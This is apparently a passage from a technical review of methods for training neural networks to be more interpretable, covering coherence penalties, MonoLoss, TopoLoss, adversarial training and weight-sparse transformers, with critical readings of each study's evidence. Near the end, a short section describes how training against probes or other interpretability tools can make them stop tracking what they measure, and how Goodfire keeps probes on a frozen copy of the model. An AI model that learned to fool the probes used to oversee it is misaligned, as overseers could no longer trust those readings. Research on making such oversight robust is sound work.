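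Chen and colleagues conjecture that whenever SGD moves from one arrangement to another, Bayesian learning makes the same change at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. The missing hexagon shows that we can't assume the converse, so calculating which solution the data favour isn't enough to predict whether training will reach it.

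More recent theory suggests that overlap can also speed up learning. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) considers an idealised case in which groups of features share a dimension completely. Each group is learned at a rate proportional to the number of its features times the sum of their variances. Four features with equal variance would be learned 16 times as fast together as one would alone, though with large errors from confusing them. This speedup is an upper limit, but it suggests that a coherence penalty could slow training even if it hardly changed the final loss, which matters when the training budget is fixed.

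### What a useful theorem would say

A theorem about training would have to specify the start, the objective and the procedure as well as the result. For the toy model, it might take this form:

Suppose the entries of W are initially independent normal variables with variance 1/m, where m is at least some stated function of d and k. After T steps of gradient descent with step size η on the task loss plus λR, the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ: coherence is at most μ*, the task loss is within ε of its minimum, and every feature that matters to the task has a direction of length at least c.

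Without the conditions on the task loss and on the lengths, training could reduce coherence by dropping features, as in the pentagon. To be useful, μ* must also be lower than the coherence at the random start, which is already μ ≈ 0.3 with 256 neurons and 1024 features, and low enough to guarantee that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every input with k active features. The coherence guarantee requires μ* < 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.11 for k = 5.

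Existing results prove parts of such a theorem. Mixon and colleagues prove convergence from almost every start, but only for infinitely small steps and without a task loss, and they show that the limit is a tight frame, not that it has a stated coherence. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves a theorem of the right form, which specifies a random start, a width and a probability, but it concerns an SAE whose target directions are fixed. The proof requires that for each feature, some latent starts with an unusually large component along that feature's direction, about √(2 log(M/d)) standard deviations for M latents. It shows that such a start is likely with enough latents, then tracks how the alignment changes at each step.

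In a network under training, the target directions also move, and each one affects the others through their overlaps. The analysis in *Incidental polysemanticity* of how a feature settles on one neuron is rigorous only if it ignores this interaction between features. The paper leaves open how likely the largest initial weight is to remain the largest once the interaction is included. Researchers would have to settle this question with a proof for the toy model before they could attempt one for a network whose features are unknown.

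## Attempts to train real networks for interpretability

Nobody has proved a theorem of that form for a network that performs a real task, but researchers have changed how they train such networks and measured the result. The feature directions in these networks are unknown, so none of the experiments below directly penalises coherence or a failure of ℓ1-recoverability. Instead, they change something observable, such as which inputs activate a unit, how weights vary across a layer, or how many weights are nonzero.

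### Rewarding units for responding to similar images

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues turned MonoScore, the average similarity of the images that activate a unit, into a training term called MonoLoss:

total loss = base loss + λ(1 − average MonoScore)

They compute the score on each training batch and average it over the units active in that batch. With their fast formula, this adds about 4% to an SAE's training time.

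Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues first applied MonoLoss to SAEs with 8192 latents, trained on the outputs of three vision models whose weights stayed fixed. The best results came from BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents across a whole batch of images. With the vision model CLIP, mean MonoScore rose from 0.361 to 0.514, and reconstruction R² fell by less than one percentage point. With a supervised image classifier, the score rose from 0.245 to 0.646, but reconstruction quality fell more. Plain ReLU SAEs lost the most reconstruction quality, and in one case their score fell slightly.

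A score should rise when training rewards it. Class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class, is a more independent check because MonoLoss does not use class labels. Purity rose in all twelve combinations of vision model and SAE type. The largest increase, from 0.152 to 0.723, was for the BatchTopK SAE on the supervised classifier.

The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a latent that responds to 100 or more images has a purity of at most one half. For the mean purity to reach 0.723, at least 44% of the active latents must respond to fewer than 100 images. But if the SAE used 64 latents per image, as intended, the average latent would respond to about 390. Either the SAE used far fewer latents per image, or a minority of very common latents accounted for most of the activations. The mean gives those common latents no more weight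 than rare ones, although they may matter most for the reconstruction.

The average MonoScore has a similar weakness because it leaves out inactive units. If two units score 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, and silencing the second unit raises it to 0.9. The reconstruction loss discourages this, but only to the extent that the second unit helps reconstruction.

In a second set of experiments, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues changed the vision models themselves. They fine-tuned the image classifier ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP with MonoLoss added to the cross-entropy loss. Applying MonoLoss to an existing layer failed because the network overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, so they applied it to a new linear layer inserted before the classifier.

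MonoLoss seems to have done little harm to accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 80.34% on ImageNet without it, between 80.25% and 80.31% with the three smaller values of λ, and 80.93% with the largest. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues present these results as an improvement, but a gain at only one of four settings is weak evidence. On the smaller datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best settings raised accuracy by 0.11 to 0.43 points.

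The evidence for cleaner units in the fine-tuned networks is mainly example images. In one comparison of two equally ranked neurons, 2837 images activated the neuron from the ordinary network and 73 activated the one trained with MonoLoss. These neurons are in a new linear layer, which can rotate features onto its own axes without changing the overlaps in the layer below. So finding monosemantic neurons there would not show that the original layers had become easier to read.

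### Matching units to regions of the data

Gaukstad and colleagues use a different term, based on their topological notion of coherence. It requires non-negative activations. Let Mᵢⱼ be the activation of unit j on input i, and let rᵢ be the vector of all activations on input i. The term first converts each unit's activations into weights that sum to 1,

vᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ² / Σ Mₗⱼ², summed over all inputs l

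and then computes how widely the unit's inputs are scattered:

Σ vᵢⱼ ‖rᵢ − r̄ⱼ‖², summed over all inputs i, where r̄ⱼ = Σ vᵢⱼ rᵢ

A matching term swaps the roles of inputs and units, and keeps the units that are active on the same input similar to each other. Further terms require every input to have a unit that describes it well and every unit to be needed for at least one input. Gaukstad and colleagues divide all distances by their average so that shrinking the activations does not reduce the penalty. They penalise only the worst inputs and units.

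If a unit responds equally to two inputs whose vectors are a distance D apart, its scatter is D²/4. A unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts therefore incurs a large penalty if the network represents the two far apart. Training can reduce this penalty by giving the unit a single meaning or by moving the vectors for cats and cars closer together.

Gaukstad and colleagues trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digit 6 rotated to 72 angles, and counted a unit as tuned if its activations concentrated on part of the circle. All units were tuned with the coherence term, compared with 63% with an ℓ1 penalty and 44% with neither. The reconstruction errors were similar, at 0.011, 0.010 and 0.012 respectively. With the digits 3 and 7 together, some runs kept the two digits separate, but others merged them into one circle and lost the distinction between them. Both solutions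 satisfied the coherence term equally well. Adding an ℓ1 penalty kept the digits separate.

Gaukstad and colleagues also tested the coherence term on a small BERT-style language model, which learns to fill in missing words. The model had two transformer blocks and a vocabulary of 2000 words. They applied the term to its token embedding, the table that assigns each word a fixed vector of 256 numbers. They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 the ten words that most activated each unit and asked whether all ten belonged to one category. On average, Claude found a single category for 87.6 of the 256 units, such as years, kinship terms, place names or hedging adverbs. It found none in a model with non-negative embeddings but no coherence term. They report that the coherence term had a negligible effect on the model's performance.

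This is a large difference from a fair baseline, but the task is easier than interpreting a hidden layer. A word's embedding doesn't depend on its context, so there are only 2000 distinct inputs, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings in any trained model. The judge also saw only each unit's ten strongest words, which can share a concept even when the unit's weaker words don't. About two thirds of the units failed even this test. Gaukstad and colleagues expected some failures because they think a model needs units that combine concepts.

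### Making neighbouring neurons alike

In parts of the brain, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether a training term that imitates this arrangement makes vision transformers easier to interpret. The term, called TopoLoss, places the neurons of a layer on a grid and adds

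α Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of neighbours

where uᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i. They trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes with α = 0, 0.1 and 1, using three random seeds for each value.

Individual neurons did not become more selective with TopoLoss. Their average selectivity was 0.234 without it and 0.236 at α = 1, on a scale from 0 (the neuron responds equally to all classes) to 1 (it responds to only one). This is unsurprising because the penalty is lowest when neighbouring neurons have identical weights, and identical neurons can all respond to the same mixture of features.

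Ranka and colleagues found that with TopoLoss, more of the network's response to a class depended on a small group of strongly active neurons. For each class, they took the 16 neurons that the class activated most, copied their values from an image of that class into the network while it processed another image, and measured how much the output changed. They divided this by the change from copying 16 random neurons. The ratio was 1.68 without TopoLoss, 2.27 at α = 0.1 and 2.79 at α = 1. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6% at α = 1.

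It is less clear whether the neurons' positions on the grid explain this change. Ranka and colleagues call the groups topographic clusters, but they chose the neurons by activation and checked their positions afterwards. At α = 0.1, the neurons in a group were not significantly closer together than without TopoLoss, although more than half of the eventual increase in the ratio had already occurred. Even at α = 1, their average distance was only 6% smaller than without TopoLoss. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests, because that test treats 60 combinations of class and seed as independent. A comparison of the three seeds gives p = 0.082.

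They also trained SAEs on these networks and found that the number of active latents fell by 11% at α = 1, from about 1274 to 1134. They interpret this as a reduction in superposition, but cautiously, because differences in accuracy alone account for 72% of the variance in the number of active latents across the nine networks. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the SAE they describe, which should keep only 32 latents active. The drop in the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the activations, from 167 to 142, is easier to interpret. If the network still represented as many features in fewer dimensions, the Welch bound on their coherence would be higher.

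### Training against adversarial inputs

In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, adversarial training reduced superposition, because overlapping features give an attacker more ways to cause errors. It does not always do so in larger networks. Bereska and colleagues trained simple fully connected and convolutional networks, as well as ResNet-18, on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. They estimated superposition as F/m, the effective number of SAE features per neuron.

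Whether the effective number of features rose or fell depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. It rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. The effect also varied with depth in ResNet-18, where early layers lost up to half of their effective features and late layers gained up to four times as many.

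Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity drops features. The toy models would belong to the second group, because they have fewer dimensions than features by design. The explanation fits the overall trends but not every result. In some networks, mild adversarial training increased the number of effective features, and stronger training reduced it below the original value.

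Adversarially trained networks often look more interpretable, but these results make it unlikely that lower superposition is the whole reason. The results also show a risk in using F/m as a training target, as Bereska and colleagues propose for future work. F/m would fall if the network dropped features, even if the remaining ones were no easier to separate. It also depends on the SAE, since latents with no role in the network can inflate it and a poor reconstruction can lower it. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F/m to compare networks rather than to count their features.

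### Why sparse activations can still be polysemantic

The most direct way to remove superposition is to allow very few neurons to be active at once. Bricken and colleagues tried this and still found polysemantic neurons. They explained the result with the earlier example of one on-off neuron and four equally common features. A more general form of their calculation shows when the problem arises.

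Suppose that exactly one feature is present on each input and that it determines the next token. The neuron is on for some set of features, which together are present with probability q. The best achievable cross-entropy is then the uncertainty about the feature that remains once the neuron's state is known,

loss = H − H₂(q), where H₂(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

and H is the uncertainty without the neuron. In the earlier example H = ln 4, and setting q = ¼ for a neuron that responds to one feature, or q = ½ for two, gives the losses calculated there.

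H₂ is largest at q = ½, so a neuron reduces the loss most when it is on for half of all inputs, regardless of which features activate it. With 100 equally common features, a monosemantic neuron reduces the loss from 4.61 to 4.55, while a neuron that responds to 50 of them reduces it to 3.91. When features are rarer, a neuron has to respond to more of them to reduce the loss as much as possible.

Squared error does not create this pressure. Suppose that the loss is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true token and 0 for the others. If the network knows only that the feature belongs to a group of s, it predicts 1/s for each and its error is 1 − 1/s. With n features and a neuron that responds to s of them, the average error is

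(s/n)(1 − 1/s) + ((n − s)/n)(1 − 1/(n − s)) = (n − 2)/n

which is the same for every s. The monosemantic and polysemantic neurons are then equally good. Bricken and colleagues note that this is possible under squared error, and that the monosemantic solution can even be better if the features differ in importance.

The argument about cross-entropy applies when there are too few neurons for the features. If three on-off neurons represent A, B and C, and all three being off represents D, the loss is zero and every neuron is monosemantic. Two polysemantic neurons can also reach zero loss if both can be on at once, for example if one turns on for A and B and the other for A and C. Polysemantic neurons have a lower loss in the original example because one on-off neuron can distinguish only two cases. Language models probably have far more features than neurons, so the argument is still relevant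 to them, but it doesn't prove that every layer must be polysemantic.

This kind of polysemanticity is worse for recovery than superposition. If an on-off neuron responds to both features A and B, and the layer contains nothing else that distinguishes them, no decoder or SAE can separate them. In superposition, the difference between two features may still be present in the hidden vector. A training method that removed superposition by making activations extremely sparse could therefore leave fewer features to recover.

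### Softmax linear units

A milder form of activation sparsity dates from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual nonlinearity in language models with the softmax linear unit. It multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share in a softmax over the layer:

output of neuron i = aᵢ exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ), summed over all neurons j

With inputs 4, 1, 1 and 1, the outputs are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The strongest neuron goes from four times as active as the others to about eighty times. If all four inputs are 1, every output is 0.25. A feature that uses one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over several neurons becomes much weaker. This favors aligning features with neurons during training.

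*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that this change increased the share of neurons that respond to a single interpretable concept without making the models worse at predicting text. However, the small outputs are not zero, and a later layer can amplify them. Features spread over many weakly active neurons could therefore still influence the network, even when each strongly active neuron seems to respond to a single concept. Examining only the neurons' top activations would miss these features.

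### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the weights much more than the activations. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer nonzero weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They allowed a quarter of the activations to be nonzero, a mild limit compared with the extreme sparsity that Bricken and colleagues tested.

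Sparse weights should favour feature directions with few nonzero entries. A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few other places in the network, so spreading a feature over many neurons uses up connections needed elsewhere.

Sparse directions have the same average squared cosine as directions spread over all the neurons, but their interference is concentrated in a few pairs, which an analyst can list. If each direction has four nonzero entries of equal size among 1024, in random places and with random signs, about 98.4% of pairs share no nonzero entry and are exactly orthogonal. Most of the remaining pairs share one and have a cosine of 0.25 or −0.25. The average squared cosine is 1/1024. When directions are spread over all the neurons, the average is the same, but nearly every pair overlaps by about 0.03. Sparse directions may even look worse by the measure μ.

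Gao and colleagues compared circuits on 20 tasks they wrote, in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when every other neuron or channel was fixed at its average activation, and counted the connections in that part. The circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model with the same loss on the training distribution.

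The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in an early layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The second neuron represents two features with directions 1 and −1, as in the earlier example. Their coherence is 1, but this does no harm because a string cannot open with both marks at once.

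Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's activation over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit, since a small circuit may still be hard to explain.

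The examples are favourable because Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple. They studied the circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day per task. The parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and components left out of the simplified description have another 1217. Some neurons, but not all, had the same meaning across the whole training distribution. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things.

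Sparse models need 100 to 1000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Greater sparsity makes circuits smaller but raises the loss, and widening the model with the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale the approach beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They do not expect such networks ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they do not propose training frontier models this way.

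As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with small layers, called bridges, that convert one model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the activation of the sparse model's neuron for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. A similar test with the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.

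Ordinary networks may also be easier to interpret than these comparisons suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in standard language models are as sparse in neurons as in SAE latents. Evaluations of a new training method should therefore compare it with both the neurons and the SAE latents of a normally trained network.

### Do the circuits and weights hold up?

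Two follow-ups from 2026 examined weight-sparse models more closely. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained similar models on simple stories and reproduced the main results with tasks such as choosing the pronoun that matches a name. But it also presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect how the full model computes its answers. The search can select any small part of the model that does the task when all other activations are frozen at their average, and the full model may do the task differently. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit severely harms performance, so the model does depend on its circuits, but they also consider this kind of freezing an imperfect test.

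Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied what single weights do across all kinds of text, so they did not have to choose tasks. For each weight, they found the places in the text where setting it to zero changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote a short Python rule for recognising such places. One weight, for instance, mattered mainly near speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted".

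To test a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied and set it to zero everywhere else. If L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L₂ the loss with the weight kept where the rule applies, the rule accounts for a share

(L₁ − L₂)/(L₁ − L₀)

of the weight's effect. They counted a weight as interpretable if this share was at least 0.75 and the opposite rule recovered at most 0.25. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions. The stricter result in the table requires a weight to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

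| Model | Nonzero weights | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | about 1% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | about 2% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | all | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | all | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Even the dense models seem to have many interpretable weights on the text used to write the rules, but the last column shows that most of those rules do not generalise to new text. Drori's two models are the best to compare because they share an architecture and training data. Of every 1000 weights in the sparse model, about 20 are nonzero, and roughly 2 of those pass. In the dense model, all 1000 are nonzero, and about 15 pass. Sparse training produces fewer interpretable weights, but it leaves about 18 unexplained instead of 985.

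This is an advantage for anyone hoping to account for a whole network. Still, more than 80% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight contributes.

### What the experiments measured

The table compares results that did not appear directly in the training objective.

| Method | Measured outcome | Without | With | Cost |
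|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoLoss, BatchTopK SAE on CLIP | Class purity | 0.144 | 0.462 | Less than one point of R² |
| Topological coherence, small BERT | Units judged interpretable, of 256 | 0 | 87.6 | Negligible loss of performance |
| TopoLoss, α = 1 | Selectivity of neurons | 0.234 | 0.236 | 1.6 points of accuracy |
| Weight sparsity | Relative size of circuits | 16 | 1 | 100 to 1000 times the computation |

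Some of these outcomes follow more directly from the training objective than others. A unit that responds to similar images will usually respond to images of the same class, so MonoLoss is likely to increase purity as a side effect. A coherence term that groups similar words will tend to produce units that look like categories. Circuit size is less closely tied to the number of nonzero weights, because a sparse network could still need most of its connections for every task.

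Measuring recovery also requires knowing the true value of some feature independently of the network. The class labels provide this, but purity measures only whether a latent's activations are correct, not whether any latent responds to most of the images in a class. An SAE whose latents each responded to a single image would have perfect purity but recover no class. Reporting how well the best latent for each class detects all of that class's images would fill this gap.

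The angles of the rotated digits are also known, and the coherence term clearly aligned units with them even though it never used them. In a simpler test with two circles, however, Gaukstad and colleagues found that all the autoencoders arranged their inputs in much the same way and differed only in their units. The term may therefore have only made information that a better decoder could already find easier to read from single units.

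Gao and colleagues provide the clearest examples of recovery in a language model. In one, a single neuron tracks the type of a quotation mark, and changing the corresponding activations in the dense model also changed its output. Shi and colleagues argue that strong claims about a feature require this kind of intervention, since a property can be readable from a hidden vector even if the network never uses it. But Gao and colleagues' examples cover only a few features in hand-picked tasks, and they do not show what share of the network's features sparse training makes recoverable.

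None of these experiments compared estimated feature directions with a known W, as the experiments on SAEs with synthetic data did. A method could therefore improve every score in the table without making the true feature directions easier to recover. The word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues would allow this comparison under fairly realistic conditions, because their features are known and occur together as words do in real text. One could train them with and without each of these terms to the same reconstruction loss, fit the same SAE to both, and compare its directions with the true ones.

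## Whether a network that scores well is easier to understand

Researchers care about low coherence or small circuits because they hope that a network with a good score will be easier for people to understand. This hope depends on five premises:

1. Features that lie along fixed directions carry everything that matters in a layer.
2. Only a few features are active on any one input.
3. If a layer scores well, some tool can recover its features.
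4. The recovered features mean something to people.
5. All of this stays true when training optimises the score.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

### Features with parts and features with shapes

Some feature directions seem to be combinations of others. *MetaSAEs*, described earlier, builds on a 2024 experiment that used a second SAE to analyse the directions of the first. One latent for Einstein broke down into components for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". *MetaSAEs* acknowledges that a latent for Einstein may still be justified.

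The choice of which directions to count as features affects the score. Suppose that the three component directions are perpendicular and contribute equally to the Einstein direction, which then has a cosine of 0.58 with each. If an analyst counts all four directions as features, μ is 0.58. Counting only the three components lowers μ to 0, but a mention of Einstein then activates three features instead of one.

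Other features don't fit on a single direction. Prieto and colleagues found the months arranged in a circle. In an idealised version, twelve unit vectors are evenly spaced in a plane, so January and July point in opposite directions and μ = 1. As with the cities and their map coordinates, the analyst could instead use the plane's two coordinates as features, which gives μ = 0. But neither coordinate means much alone. If January is at 0°, a first coordinate of 0.5 could mean either March or November.

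Such shapes may be common. In his 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that representations in neural networks have a lot of curved structure, which still takes researchers considerable effort to describe. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam describe a shift from SAEs towards studying this geometry.

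These examples show that the meaningful unit can be a small group of directions. They are still consistent with the equation h = Wf, which holds for the circle if f contains the two coordinates. A tool that recovers the plane is useful, but someone still has to notice the circle in it, and the three surrogates don't measure that step.

The results of *MetaSAEs* also suggest that some composite directions reflect real structure in the data. *MetaSAEs* penalizes directions that a second SAE can rebuild. A moderate penalty reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5%, but the strongest penalty increased it by 3 to 4% and increased reconstruction error by 13 to 20%. *MetaSAEs* attributes this to too strong a penalty separating directions that overlap for good reason. These results contradict the paper's claim that the effect grows steadily with the strength of the penalty.

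The evidence for sparsity is hard to assess because SAEs impose it. The SAEs in *MetaSAEs* use an average of 64 latents per input because their training fixes that number, so the count isn't evidence of how many features the network itself uses. However, the premise doesn't require extreme sparsity. If the directions in a layer of 4096 neurons behaved like random ones, ℓ1 minimisation with a known W could usually recover nearly 300 active features.

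### From a good score to a working tool

The step from a good score to recovering the features has the strongest support, since part of it is a theorem. But the theorem assumes that the analyst knows W, and SAEs often fail to find W even when the features would be easy to recover with it.

One reply is that people who train a network can do more than an analyst who receives the finished model. They could train a decoder alongside the network and keep it, or restrict the weights so that each direction uses only a few neurons. Either approach makes recovery more plausible, but nobody has proved that either works for a language model.

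### A perfect score without meaning

Even perfect recovery might not help anyone understand the network. Suppose a layer has to represent which one of 10,000 concepts a text is about, such as dogs, grief or tax law. The concepts are placed at random in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, and the layer has one neuron for each row and one for each column. A text about dogs activates the two neurons for that concept's row and column. This loses no information, because every concept has its own pair of neurons. A neuron in the next layer can detect dogs by responding only when both neurons are active.

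If the rows and columns count as the features, the layer scores perfectly on all three measures. It has 200 features, each on its own neuron, and only two are active at a time. Coherence is zero, every f is recoverable and every neuron is monosemantic by the exact definition. But each row contains 100 unrelated concepts, so a person learns almost nothing from knowing that row 37 is active.

If the concepts are treated as the features, the same layer scores much worse. Concepts in the same row or column share one of their two neurons, so their directions have a cosine of ½ and μ = 0.5. The layer is recoverable when one concept is active but not when two are. For example, two concepts at opposite corners of a rectangle in the grid activate the same four neurons as the two at the other corners.

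An SAE might still find the human concepts. If it had a latent for each concept, it could represent each text with one latent of value 1.41. If it had a latent for each row and column, it would need two latents of value 1, which total 2, so an ℓ1 penalty would favour the concepts. The SAE would find them only if it had at least 10,000 latents and texts rarely contained two concepts at once.

A stronger reply is that training is unlikely to produce a random grid. In such a grid, dogs and wolves would usually have no neuron in common, so what the network learned about one would not carry over to the other. A grid whose rows grouped similar concepts would generalise better. Training should therefore favour meaningful features, but these need only be useful for the task, and people may have no words for them.

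MonoScore would detect the problem in an image version of this layer. If two pictures of the same concept have similarity 0.9 and all other pairs have 0.1, a row neuron scores only about 0.11. MonoScore can detect it because it uses image similarities from a separate vision model. Coherence and ℓ1-recoverability use no such information about meaning.

### What sparsity can and cannot settle

A theorem of Locatello and colleagues from 2019 explains why some outside information is necessary. It concerns disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each number tracks one independent cause of variation in the data, such as an object's colour or its position. Let z be a vector of two or more independent factors with a known probability density. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions g such that g(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while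 almost everywhere

∂gᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

In other words, every new factor mixes all the original ones.

The simplest example has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45° gives (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal. A model that generates images from the original factors can produce the same images from the rotated ones if it first undoes the rotation, so the images alone are not enough to identify the right pair.

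Disentanglement without labels therefore requires assumptions about the model and the data, such as the premises that features are linear and sparse. When only one of two sparse features is active, rotating the pair by 45° makes both new features active, so assuming sparsity can rule out the rotation. Hillar and Sommer's theorem shows that, with enough varied data, sparsity determines W up to order and scale.

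But the grid of 10,000 concepts is also linear and sparse. Sparsity can help identify the variables a network uses, but it does not ensure that people can understand them.

*MetaSAEs* tested the meaning of latents with fuzzing, in which a language model describes each latent and a judge model uses the description to tell a real example from an altered one. The score is 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if it is guessing. The moderate penalty raised the average score from 0.230 to 0.248. With two options, the judge's accuracy therefore rose from about 61.5% to 62.4%. The improvement is statistically significant, but the score is still far below 1.

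The individual examples are also ambiguous. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", which the new training split into one for "excessively" and one for "also". The original latent scored 0.727, while the new ones scored 0.681 and 0.174. A latent for "let" scored 0.641, and its three replacements scored 0.646, 0.497 and 0.273. The replacements may separate the meanings correctly, but the judge found most of them harder to recognise from their descriptions. Training for narrower features can therefore conflict with making features easy to describe.

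### Can a designer guess the right concepts?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that any objective chosen in advance will make networks interpretable. He argues that the world divides naturally into certain concepts, which he calls its ontology, and that a network trained on the world largely shares this structure. He compares designing an architecture or a penalty without first discovering the ontology to drawing a map of New York City without looking at it.

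Wentworth's first example is the decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions. People can read a single tree, but random forests, which combine many trees, turned out to be about as hard to interpret as neural networks. Wentworth accepts that information in the world is sparse, but this does not show that the ℓ1 norm is the right way to measure sparsity, or that neuron activations are what should be sparse. A designer who guesses wrong also learns little, because they can see from the messy network that the guess was wrong but not how to correct it.

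All three surrogates assume something about how a network represents concepts, which is a serious objection to using them as measures of interpretability. Coherence favours separate directions even for related concepts, and monosemanticity treats the neuron as the natural unit. Recoverability makes the least specific assumption, but it still presumes a list of features of which only a few are active at a time.

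A researcher behind Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models replied that an assumption about features can be partly right. SAEs rely only on the assumption that features are sparse, yet their latents seem closer to real concepts than neurons are. Weight sparsity adds the assumption that each feature interacts with few others, and adding it made some circuits much simpler. Researchers could keep adding constraints and check whether each one helps.

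The evidence from SAEs is weaker than this reply suggests, because SAEs with nearly random directions have scored well on several evaluations. The bracket circuit is better evidence. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted a mistake on long lists, which would have been unlikely if their description of the circuit had been entirely wrong.

Another commenter pointed out that a constraint should reduce performance only if it prevents the network from finding the right structure. A constraint that captures real structure might even improve performance. Designers can therefore learn more from a constraint's effect on performance than Wentworth acknowledges, though the effect is hard to interpret. Weight sparsity makes networks much less efficient, which suggests that the constraint is far from ideal or that current hardware and software suit it badly. A penalty that doesn't reduce performance may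 fit the world well, or it may be too weak to change anything.

A third commenter, who had trained a language model on DNA, reported examples of both outcomes. The commenter hoped to find a neuron for a 22-letter DNA motif, but instead found a group of neurons that each responded to one position in it, which nobody would have chosen as features in advance. Building in the symmetry between the two strands of DNA, however, made training much faster. That constraint came from an established fact about the data, which is the kind of evidence Wentworth asks for.

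The researcher from Gao's team also argued that an interpretable network can be useful without matching the best models. A network 100 times less efficient would be roughly one GPT generation behind, and could still help researchers develop a theory of intelligence. The researcher compared it to receiving a fully explained GPT-3 without instructions for building another. The team had put little effort into making its training efficient, so the efficiency could still improve.

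This is a good reason to train interpretable networks as objects of study. The results would help explain a larger, ordinary model only if that model uses similar concepts and mechanisms.

### When training optimises the score

The last premise is that a measure stays informative when training optimises it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) discusses Goodhart's law, the general problem that a measure may stop being reliable once it becomes a target.

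Training a network for low coherence does not weaken the coherence guarantee for ℓ1 minimisation, which is a theorem about every W with columns of length 1. But no theorem connects the features in W with the ones that matter for the task, or with concepts people understand. An association between low coherence and interpretability found in ordinary networks may therefore not hold in networks trained for low coherence.

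Training on the output of an interpretability tool is riskier. A typical tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property, such as whether a claim is false, from a network's hidden vectors. Its accuracy was measured on particular networks and data, and may no longer hold once training changes the network. A coherence penalty for a language model falls between these cases, because the formula is fixed but the estimate of W has to come from a tool such as an SAE.

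### The debate over Goodfire's programme

Goodfire wants to use such tools to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. For example, ordinary training on a text that solves a maths problem in the style of a pirate improves the model's maths but also encourages it to talk like a pirate. To separate these effects, Goodfire compares the gradient with the directions of an SAE to see how much the text would strengthen each feature. A person or another model could then keep the maths and reject the style. Goodfire's guiding principle is to give gradient descent an acceptable alternative, because trying to block what the data teach tends to fail.

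Goodfire's first test, *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce false claims by the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT. The probes identify doubtful claims and score the model's attempts to correct or retract them. These scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. During training, the probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, so no gradient flows through them into the model being trained.

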